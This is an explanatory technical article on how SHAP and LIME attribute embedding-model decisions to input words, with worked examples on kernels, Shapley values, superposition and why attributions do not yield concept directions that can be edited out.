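# SHAP and LIME as explanations of embedding-model decisions, and why they do not yield features that can be edited out

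## Embedding models, their decisions, and what counts as a feature

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explain the output of a machine-learning model. For a single prediction, each method gives every part of the input, such as each word of a text, a number for its contribution. An embedding model turns a text, an image or another item into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a search engine, classifier or recommender then computes with that list in place of the original. Users of such systems may want to know why one document came first, or why a filter blocked a message. Some also want to remove the influence of a property that should not count, such as a job applicant's gender, and hope to use the explanation to find a part of the model they can take out. Whether they can do so depends on what an embedding is and on which of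 several meanings of "feature" is intended.

### From a text to a vector

An embedding, or vector, is a list of numbers called coordinates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe embeddings as dense vectors of fixed size that represent texts of varying length. A two-word query and a long contract have the same number of coordinates, so a computer can compare them with simple arithmetic.

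EmbeddingGemma 2, a Google model of 2026, follows the usual steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies 512 numbers for each token. Twenty-four layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then recompute those numbers layer by layer. In each layer the vector of a token takes in information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank". The model averages the finished token vectors into one (this step is pooling), multiplies the average by a matrix that turns 512 numbers into 768, and divides the result by its own length. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, write the last two operations as

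E = f(P) / ‖f(P)‖

where P is the average, f is the multiplication by the matrix and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Averaging was already the default in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early model for making sentence vectors that one can compare directly. Gemini Embedding 2, a larger Google model, also averages, and Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, give its output as 3,072 numbers, whether the input is text, image, audio or video. Among the leading models in a table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, the length runs from 1,024 to 5,376.

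These steps do not reserve a coordinate for any word. Every word influences every token vector before averaging, which then removes the remaining order.

Two formulas do most of the comparing. The dot product of vectors a and b multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths, so that only the angle between the vectors matters:

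cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling a doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine. For EmbeddingGemma 2, the dot product and cosine are equal because every embedding has length 1.

Training also works through these similarities. Developers collect pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the model so that matching pairs score high and mismatched pairs low. In the standard loss that Zhang and colleagues give, the quantity to minimise for one question is

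−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity of a mismatched pair, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The formula contains similarities between whole vectors and no term for any single coordinate. This will matter below.

### Three kinds of decision

A further rule is needed to turn an embedding into a decision. In the simplest case, the rule is a classifier that uses only one embedding. For example, a bank's help desk receives the message "my new card never arrived" and has to route it to the right team. The classifier has a list of weights w for each team, computes each team's score as w · e + b, where e is the message's embedding and b is a constant, and picks the team with the highest score.

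A threshold match compares the embeddings of two texts. For example, a question-and-answer forum computes the cosine between the embedding of a new question and that of each old one, and flags the new question as a duplicate if any cosine exceeds, say, 0.85. The operator chooses the threshold, and using the same one for every pair makes sense only if a given cosine indicates roughly the same closeness across pairs. Schechter Vera and colleagues added small penalties during training to calibrate the scores for such uses.

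Embedding models are also used for ranking. A recruiter types "data analyst with retail experience", and the software sorts a thousand CVs by the cosine between each CV's embedding and the query's. Web search does this on a far larger scale. The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba* describes embeddings as the first filter, which finds candidates among billions of pages before other models process them. A ranking has no fixed cut-off. If two better matches arrive, a CV can drop from third place to fifth while its score stays the same, so explaining its score only partly explains its place.

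The choice of explanation method also depends on whether a decision involves one embedding or two. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that methods built for a single input do not suffice for explaining a similarity score, because the score comes from the interaction of two inputs. Their alternative is pairwise attribution, which scores pairs of words, one from each text.

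### Three things called a feature

Suppose one of the recruiter's CVs contains the line "captain of the women's rowing team". The word "women's" is a feature in the sense of an input unit, which is a part of the input that an explanation can score. In an image, an input unit might be a small square of pixels. SHAP and LIME, as usually applied to text, score input units.

A programmer who inspects the stored embedding of that CV sees 768 numbers, called coordinates, and may call each one a feature. Coordinates can be scored too. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed the coordinates of several models one at a time and measured the effect on retrieval and classification. For E5-large, which has 1,024 coordinates, removing any one of 430 of them slightly improved the average classification score. The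 result shows which coordinates help or hurt, but not what any of them means.

The recruiter's worry about gender concerns something else again, a concept direction. This is a direction in the space of embeddings along which vectors move when a recognisable property is present. The best-known example comes from embeddings of single words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite it as part of the case for treating concepts as directions, and mention that one can obtain a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". In its general form the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. An embedding is approximately a weighted sum,

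e ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + ρ₃w₃ + …

in which each w is the direction of one concept and each ρ is the degree to which the text has that concept. It remains a hypothesis about trained models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### Why a coordinate rarely has one meaning

Concept directions generally don't coincide with coordinates, so an engineer can't expect to remove gender by setting a single coordinate, such as coordinate 212, to zero. There are two separate reasons for this, and only one of them is that an embedding has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent.

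The choice of axes is largely arbitrary. A basis is the set of axes that defines a vector's coordinates, and the same vector has different coordinates in a different basis, just as a town has different map references on two grids. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying a random invertible transformation to all word embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next. Every coordinate changes, but the outputs stay identical. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two concepts lie exactly on two axes. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both concepts, although no information is lost.

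Rotating all embeddings together leaves every dot product and cosine unchanged, so the standard training loss does not favor meaningful axes. In some recent models, the loss does treat groups of coordinates differently. Gemini Embedding 2 also applies its loss separately to the first 768 and the first 1,536 coordinates, so that customers can store shorter vectors. This makes the early coordinates more useful as a group, but a rotation within the first 768 still does not change the loss. In EmbeddingGemma 2, the coordinates also depend on one another, because all 768 are weighted sums of the same 512 numbers. Changing only one by hand will usually give a vector that the model could not have produced from any input.

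Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, transformed embeddings using independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for axes whose values vary independently. On the new axes, most values were close to zero, the axes were easier to interpret, and the cosine similarity became a sum of contributions from shared meanings. So unreadable original coordinates don't rule out readable axes. But a change of basis cannot produce more axes than the space has dimensions.

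A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, and language contains far more concepts than that. A model can still represent them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works when concepts are sparse, meaning that any one text involves only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

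Shi and colleagues work through an example with three concepts, represented as directions in a plane 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −½. If a text has only the first concept, with strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If all three concepts are present equally, the three vectors cancel and leave the same zero vector as a text with none of them, so no method of reading the vector can tell the two texts apart.

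In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. Among d directions of equal length in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more. With 10,000 concepts, a number chosen only for illustration, in the 512 independent dimensions of EmbeddingGemma 2, that minimum is about 0.04. The largest overlap in a real model could be higher. Elhage and colleagues cite a separate result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space can grow exponentially with its dimensions if a small fixed overlap is allowed.

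The geometry is more certain than the extent to which real embedding models behave this way. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each concept in an embedding spreads over several coordinates and that each coordinate serves several concepts. Takeshita and colleagues found that deleting a random half of the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10 per cent across six models and 26 tasks. This fits the assumption, because one would expect more damage if each coordinate alone carried one concept. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that random deletion removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones, an explanation that is compatible with superposition but does not prove it.

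### Two requests

A user who complains about the recruiter's ranking may be making either of two requests. One is to know which parts of the input drove the decision. The answer is a set of attributions, each a number that measures how much one input unit, or one coordinate, contributed to one output. Suppose the CV scores 0.71 against the query, and 0.66 with the word "women's" removed. A simple attribution for that word is 0.05, but this number can depend on how the word is removed. One could delete it, replace it with a neutral word, or average over many words that might have stood there, and the three procedures can give three different numbers. Whatever stands in for the missing word is called the baseline, and an attribution is meaningful only relative to a baseline.

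The other request is "remove this property from what the model uses". It concerns every CV, including ones that nobody has read yet, and the answer to it is an operation. Deleting "women's" from one CV does not carry it out, since a first name, a school or a pronoun may convey the same property. What the user needs is an edit, a change to the embedding itself before the software computes the decision. If w is a direction of length 1 that carries gender, the simplest edit subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along it:

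e′ = e − (e · w) w

For this edit to do what the user wants, the directions should be disentangled, meaning that each carries one concept, which can be changed without changing the others. If directions overlap, removing one can alter how the others are represented. In the earlier example of three concepts at 120 degrees, removing the first concept's direction leaves the other two pointing in exactly opposite ways. A text that has both in equal measure then becomes indistinguishable from a text that has neither, although the two could be told apart before the edit. If the overlaps in a model were as small as 0.04, the damage from a single removal might be too small to notice, so the size of the problem in a real model has to be measured.

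The two requests also require different amounts of knowledge. Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims: that some decoder can read a property from a vector, that one has found the model's actual directions, and that intervening on a direction changes behaviour through the supposed mechanism. A user who wants to remove a feature needs a direction and evidence that intervening on it changes the decision. An attribution to the word "women's" may well be correct, but it describes only one text and one score and does not identify a direction.

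Several kinds of evidence help show whether the gap between the requests can be closed. Formal results establish, under stated assumptions, what anyone could infer about a model's behaviour from attributions. Controlled experiments plant a known cause in a model or its data and check whether an explanation identifies it, while user studies test whether explanations help people judge the model better. Measurements on similarity models cover cases where a score depends on two texts. Editing experiments, some of which use sparse autoencoders to find directions, change the embedding and measure the effect on the decision and on everything else the embedding encoded.

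## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME produces attributions by changing an input many times, recording how the model's output responds, and fitting a simple model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate only has to imitate the model near that one input, which is why LIME's name includes the word "local". For text, the surrogate is a weighted sum with one weight per word, and those weights are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the method for classifiers of any type and tested it with simulated and human users.

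### The procedure

The user begins by choosing units that a person can understand. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the distinct words of the input. A list of ones and zeros, x′, records which words are present, so the list for the original text x is all ones. The classifier may compute with word embeddings, but the explanation refers only to words. For images, the units are contiguous patches of similar pixels.

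LIME then makes altered copies of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe the released software's method in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If the text has d distinct words, the software draws a number s between 1 and d, each equally likely, then picks s of those words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. On average this removes about half the words, and what remains is often not English. One sample in *black box text classifiers*, a page of documentation for the Python library ELI5, begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". Each altered text z has its own list of ones and zeros, z′.

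The software runs the model on every altered text and stores the output f(z), usually the probability of one class. It also gives each altered text a weight that is larger the closer the text is to the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In this exponential kernel, D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 when nothing has changed and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small σ makes it fall quickly, so only near-copies get much weight.

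For text, D is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The software computes it from the lists of ones and zeros, not from the embeddings. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the distance then depends only on the share of words deleted, s/d, and equals 1 − √(1 − s/d). With the default width, a text that has lost half its words gets a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14. Deleting "not" changes the distance as much as deleting "the", even if one deletion moves the embedding much further than the other.

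The remaining steps produce the explanation. To keep it short, the user sets a maximum number of words, K. Lasso, a type of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero, selects K words. A second regression then finds the weights of those K words by minimising the weighted squared loss

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where g is the surrogate, g(z′) = w · z′, and w is its list of weights. The sum runs over all altered texts. Each term is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the weight of that text. The software also fits an intercept, a constant that stands for the output when every word is absent.

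Ribeiro and colleagues put the whole procedure into one objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of input x, G is the family of surrogates (linear models), and "argmin" selects the member of G that minimizes the bracketed expression. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which for text is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would require trying every set of K words, so LIME approximates it by selecting words with Lasso and then refitting. Ribeiro and colleagues call the result a sparse linear explanation. It is sparse because it uses few words, and it doesn't break the embedding down into a few directions.

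### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment model scores the text "not good" at −0.4. Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the text, so LIME can use them all. "Good" alone scores 0.6, while "not" alone and the empty text both score 0. The table gives these scores and the outputs of two surrogates, each fitted by least squares with an intercept.

| Text | "not" | "good" | Model's score | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
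|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

If all four texts count equally, the best surrogate has an intercept of 0.25, a coefficient of −0.5 for "not" and a coefficient of +0.1 for "good". A user would conclude that "good" pushed the score up slightly. If the full text instead has weight 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the intercept becomes 0.67 and the coefficients become −0.8 for "not" and −0.2 for "good". The coefficient for "good" changes sign even though the model and its four scores are the same.

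The reason is that "good" has two different effects. Added to the empty text, it raises the score by 0.6. Added to "not", it lowers the score by 0.4. The surrogate has room for only one number and must take an average of the two. Equal weights give each effect a share of one half, and (0.6 − 0.4)/2 is 0.1. In general, the share of the effect measured next to the full text is

(1/π₁ + 1/π₀) / (1/π₂ + 2/π₁ + 1/π₀)

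where the subscript is the number of words present. For weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 this is 12/15, or 0.8, and 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 is −0.2. The same shares turn the two effects of "not", which are −1.0 beside "good" and 0 alone, into −0.8.

For a two-word text, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the default kernel gives a weight of 1 to the full text, about 0.50 to a text with one word removed, and about 0.0003 to the text with both removed. The attributions would then be roughly −1.0 and −0.4 if each text counted once. In an actual run, the software draws some texts more often than others, which adds to their weight.

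Each of these fits is reasonable, because "good" raises the score when it stands alone and lowers it after "not", and the kernel determines how much weight each case gets. But no surrogate of this form can reproduce all four scores, because "not" reverses the effect of "good" and a sum of separate word effects cannot express a reversal. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered texts and showing the user that figure along with the explanation.

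### What the user has to choose

The kernel width is one of several settings that affect the explanation. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the LIME software, defaults to 5,000 altered texts, a kernel width of 25 and a list of 10 words. (The width of 25 corresponds to 0.25 in Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, because the code multiplies distances by 100.) Interpreto, another library, makes only 100 altered texts by default and lets users choose tokens, words or sentences as units. It also fits the surrogate to the model's raw scores unless the user asks for probabilities. This choice matters because two words whose effects add up on the scale of raw scores may not do so on the scale of probabilities.

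Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the attribution for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. LIME samples differently for tables of numbers, and for that case Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that changing one parameter can make an important feature vanish from the explanation. SHAP's regression version avoids choosing a kernel width by taking its weights from a formula in game theory.

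Increasing K, the number of words in the explanation, makes it more complete but harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 in their simulated experiments and left other values to later work. Words that are not among the K selected receive no attribution, which a reader may easily mistake for an attribution of zero.

The user must also choose a baseline, which is what replaces a deleted unit. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) compared six baselines for missing image patches: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of the patch. They measured agreement between explanations with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two top lists share by the number that appear in either. The index stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 altered images. Drawing more samples does not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the difference in baselines.

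### Why two runs can disagree

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text with the same settings can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the method is fairly robust to sampling noise because of the kernel, but they left open how many samples to use. Later work has challenged that claim, and *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's samples more efficiently, describes instability as the most frequent criticism of the method.

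Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each time asking for the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently. The Lasso step contributed to this inconsistency because it raises the chance of selecting irrelevant features.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) used LIME to explain three transformer classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They varied the number of altered texts from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with those made at the default of 5,000. Average similarity was 82 per cent and 84 per cent on two collections of texts, and 71.5 per cent on film reviews. Explanations of longer documents differed more, and the differences shrank as the number of altered texts rose. Burger and colleagues also note that an earlier study, which used only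 500 altered texts, greatly overestimated the instability.

The number of possible deletions helps explain the effect of length. The bank customer's message "my new card never arrived" has five words and therefore 32 versions, so 5,000 draws will almost certainly include every version the software can produce. A text with 20 distinct words has over a million versions, and 5,000 draws cover less than half a per cent of them.

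Tan and colleagues traced a more severe instability, in explanations of images, to the kernel itself. LIME keeps or drops each patch with equal probability, so a typical altered version of a 20-patch image lacks ten patches. At the default kernel width of 0.25, its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even an image that lacks a single patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. Images that close to the original turn up about twice in 100,000 draws, so almost no sample contributes anything to the loss. The ridge penalty in the software's regression, which grows with the squares of the surrogate's weights, therefore dominates. It pushes those weights close to zero, and their order is largely random.

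In experiments on 100 images with ten random seeds (numbers that start a computer's random draws), the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 with over 2,000 samples, which means that two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches. To fix this, Tan and colleagues built the kernel into the sampling, so that LIME draws near-copies more often and counts each one fully. This variant converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, but gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. It was also more stable on a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews, especially when the kernel was narrow.

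The default text kernel is much less extreme, since it gives a weight of 0.50 to a text that has lost half its words. Vanishing weights are therefore unlikely to explain the variation that Burger and colleagues saw, and their study did not determine its source. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable, but this only hides the variation, because another seed would give a different explanation.

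### What theory has established for text

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's attributions converge to fixed values that depend on the model, the text and the settings. The number of samples required by their guarantee is too large to be a practical guide. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the width, and the latter factor is e¹⁶⁰ at the default width. But with the default 5,000 samples, the attributions for simple models closely matched the theoretical values across 100 runs.

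With a very wide kernel, the value for a word has a readable form. Up to a constant factor and a small error, it is

E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k present]

where E is an average over LIME's altered texts and the sum runs over the other words k. A word gets a high attribution if the model's output is higher when that word survives than when other words of the same text do. The attribution is therefore relative to the rest of the text.

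Mardaoui and Garreau checked LIME against a known answer for two kinds of simple model. One was a decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large positive weights to those three words and almost no weight to the rest. The other was a linear model over TF-IDF vectors, which have one coordinate for every word in the dictionary, with larger values for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's attribution for each word was about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. These results are reassuring, but they leave out LIME's selection of K words. Both models also treat each word as a separate quantity, unlike an embedding model.

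Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, came closer to embedding models. They analysed a classifier with a single attention layer, the component that lets the tokens of a transformer exchange information. In their version of LIME, a special "unknown" token takes the place of each deleted word. For a long text without repeated words, a wide kernel and a layer with only one attention head, their result reduces to approximately

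attribution of word j ≈ (3/2) W (α_j v_j − α_h v_h)

Here v_j is the vector the layer computes for the word, α_j is the attention the word receives, and W contains the weights of the final classifier. The symbols with h are the same quantities for the unknown token in the same position. If the word and the unknown token contribute about equally, the attribution is near zero, even if the word contributes a lot. Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement carefully.

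Because the formula includes W, LIME correctly gives a small attribution to a word that receives a lot of attention but that the final classifier ignores. Attention weights alone would make that word look important. Lopardo and colleagues caution that approximation errors may build up over many layers, so the formula may not apply to models like EmbeddingGemma 2, which has 24 layers.

### Running LIME on an embedding-based classifier

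LIME needs very little from an embedding-based classifier. According to ELI5, the user supplies a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for each text and class. In Contextual AI's software tutorial, *LIME Text Explainer via XAI*, this function takes two lines: one turns the raw text into a vector and the other passes the vector to a classifier. For the bank's help desk, the function would call the embedding model and then compute w · e + b for each team. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly applied LIME to a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) whose input was the average of a review's word embeddings, drawing 15,000 samples per explanation.

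The function has to start from raw text. Each word influences the vectors of the others, so an engineer cannot subtract a removed word's part from the stored embedding. The embedding model must process every altered text in full, which means 5,000 runs for one explanation at the default setting. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees with that many samples took under three seconds, while one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took around ten minutes.

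The embedding does not appear in LIME's explanation. For a fixed set of altered texts, and ignoring the step that selects K words, LIME's attributions are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. A team's score, w · e + b, is a weighted sum of the 768 coordinates of e plus a constant. The attribution for "card" therefore adds up the word's effects on all 768 coordinates, each multiplied by its classifier weight, and many different sets of coordinate changes would give the same total. An engineer could score the coordinates instead, but individual coordinates rarely have a meaning of their own.

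Some model behaviour also cannot be described in terms of the chosen units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned images as "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain this prediction, because the toning belongs to the whole image and greying out one patch leaves it everywhere else. If the software instead fills the gap with the patch's average colour, that patch stays sepia too. Similarly, if a text classifier responds to formal style, deleting almost any single word leaves the style intact. LIME would still return a list of weighted words, but the list could not include "formal style".

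## How SHAP explains a prediction

SHAP scores a word by averaging the effect of adding it to every possible selection of the other words. LIME's surrogate also averages, as the sentiment model's scores for "not good" showed, but with weights from a kernel that the user can change. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took SHAP's weights from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

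### The Shapley value

Shapley's formula comes from cooperative game theory, which assumes that every group of players would earn a known amount by working together. In SHAP, the players are the input units. The amount a group S earns, written v(S), is the model's output when only the units in S are present. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

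where M is the number of units, |S| is the number of units in S, and M! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to M. The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S, and the first is the weight of that change.

Suppose the units are added one at a time, with all M! orders equally likely. The weight is the probability that exactly the units in S are already present when i is added, so the Shapley value is the average change that a unit causes when it is added. Each group size has the same total weight. In the bank customer's message "my new card never arrived", the change from adding "card" to the empty group has a weight of one fifth, and the changes from adding it to the six possible pairs of other words have a combined weight of one fifth.

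The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. The sentiment model scores the empty text and "not" at 0, "good" at 0.6 and "not good" at −0.4. If "not" is added first, it leaves the score at 0, and "good" then lowers it by 0.4. In the other order, "good" raises the score by 0.6, and "not" then lowers it by 1.0.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives | Sum |
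|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

LIME gives the same two attributions as SHAP if it weights all four texts equally. With three or more words, the two methods' attributions generally differ even with equal weights.

### Why deleting a word gives a different answer

Deleting "good" raises the score by 0.4, from −0.4 to 0, although a user who sees the word's attribution of +0.1 might expect the score to fall. Deleting "not" instead raises the score by 1.0, twice the size of that word's attribution.

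Neither deletion nor SHAP is wrong here, but they measure different things. Deletion measures how much a word changes the score when all the other words are present. SHAP averages that change with the changes the word causes in shorter texts, so the effect of "good" on its own, in a text the user did not write, gets half the weight in its attribution. The SHAP attributions add up to the score, whereas the two deletion effects, −1.0 for "not" and −0.4 for "good", add up to −1.4.

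A word's SHAP attribution matches the effect of deleting the word when that effect is the same whatever the other words are. This is unlikely in a transformer, whose token vectors depend on one another, so the attribution is not a reliable guide to what deleting the word will do.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has a certain set of desirable properties. They consider explanations of the form

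g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where z′ records which units are present, as in LIME, and φ₀ is the output when all units are absent. They then require three properties:

- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input. LIME does not guarantee this. With equal weights, its surrogate gives "not good" a score of −0.15 instead of −0.4.
- Missingness: a unit that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
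- Consistency: this property compares two models. If adding a unit changes the new model's output by at least as much as the old model's, whichever other units are present, then the unit's attribution must not be lower for the new model. (A larger increase or a smaller decrease both qualify.)

According to their theorem, only the Shapley value satisfies all three, but the theorem as published is not quite right. It relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two units with the same effect in every group must receive the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency implies symmetry, but Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a counterexample.

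The counterexample is a rule that removes the units in a fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. If "not" always goes first, it gets −1.0, and "good" gets the remaining 0.6. These add up to −0.4, and the rule is consistent because each attribution is one of the changes that the consistency condition compares. But the rule can give different credit to units that contribute equally. In van Batenburg's example, two units produce an output of 1 each on their own and 3 together, and the rule gives 2 to one and 1 to the other. He proves that the Shapley value is the unique solution once symmetry, which requires equal credit for such units, is added and the conditions apply only to units present in the input. SHAP's values don't change, but justifying them requires this fourth property.

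The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that an explanation is additive, with one number per unit, so it cannot express a reversal, and neither can LIME's surrogate. The second is that the way of representing absence is fixed in advance, because v(S) is undefined until someone chooses what the model receives in place of the missing units. If that choice changes, the theorem singles out different numbers.

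None of the properties requires a word's attribution to match the effect of deleting that word. Consistency compares a model with an altered version, but it requires only that a unit's attribution not fall if its contributions rise or stay the same, so it does not help an engineer decide what to alter. The theorem gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value to other additive attributions, but it does not show that any additive attribution answers the user's question.

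### Kernel SHAP: LIME's regression with a different kernel

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression will produce Shapley values if one changes its settings. Kernel SHAP, the resulting method, drops the complexity penalty, keeps the weighted squared loss, and uses the kernel

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of units present and C(M, k) is the number of different groups of k units. If k is 0 or M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly for the empty text and the full text. In practice, as Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) explain in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, one replaces the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

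The table compares this kernel with LIME's default for the five-word message. The two kernels use different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Words kept | Number of such texts | LIME's default weight for each | Kernel SHAP's weight for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 4 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
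| 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives a message cut down to a single word, such as "card", the same weight as the message with only one word removed. Its explanations are therefore local only in that they concern one input, and they depend as much on the model's behaviour far from that input as on its behaviour nearby.

For "not good", the infinite weights set φ₀ to 0 and the sum of the attributions to −0.4. The kernel gives each of the single-word texts a weight of ½, so the regression has to minimise

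½ (0 − φ_not)² + ½ (0.6 − φ_good)²

subject to φ_not + φ_good = −0.4. The solution is −0.5 and +0.1, as before. The surrogate now scores "good" alone at 0.1 instead of 0.6 and "not" alone at −0.5 instead of 0. So attributions that add up perfectly may still come from a surrogate that fits badly, and local accuracy is no evidence of a good fit.

Pelegrina and colleagues write the regression's solution as a matrix multiplied by the list of model outputs. The matrix depends only on which groups of units the software tries, so the same matrix can be reused for every text with the same number of units, which is practical when there are many texts to explain.

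### What stands in for an absent word

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so SHAP has to fill in the missing part. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill it in. In the formulas below, x is the input being explained, X is a random input, r is a fixed reference input, and the subscript "rest" refers to the units outside S.

- Conditional expectation: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. One averages the model's output over inputs that share the units in S with the original.
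- Independent sampling, also called marginal or interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. One fills the gaps from randomly chosen background inputs, regardless of the units in S.
- A fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest). One fills the gaps from a single input, which for text could be a row of mask tokens (special tokens that stand for a hidden word).

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectation. They treated independent sampling as an approximation that is valid if the units are independent. If the model is also linear, the average input can serve as a single reference. Kernel SHAP normally uses independent sampling, with the training data as background. Each background input requires its own model run, so an explanation with a background of 100 messages takes 100 times as many runs as one with a single reference.

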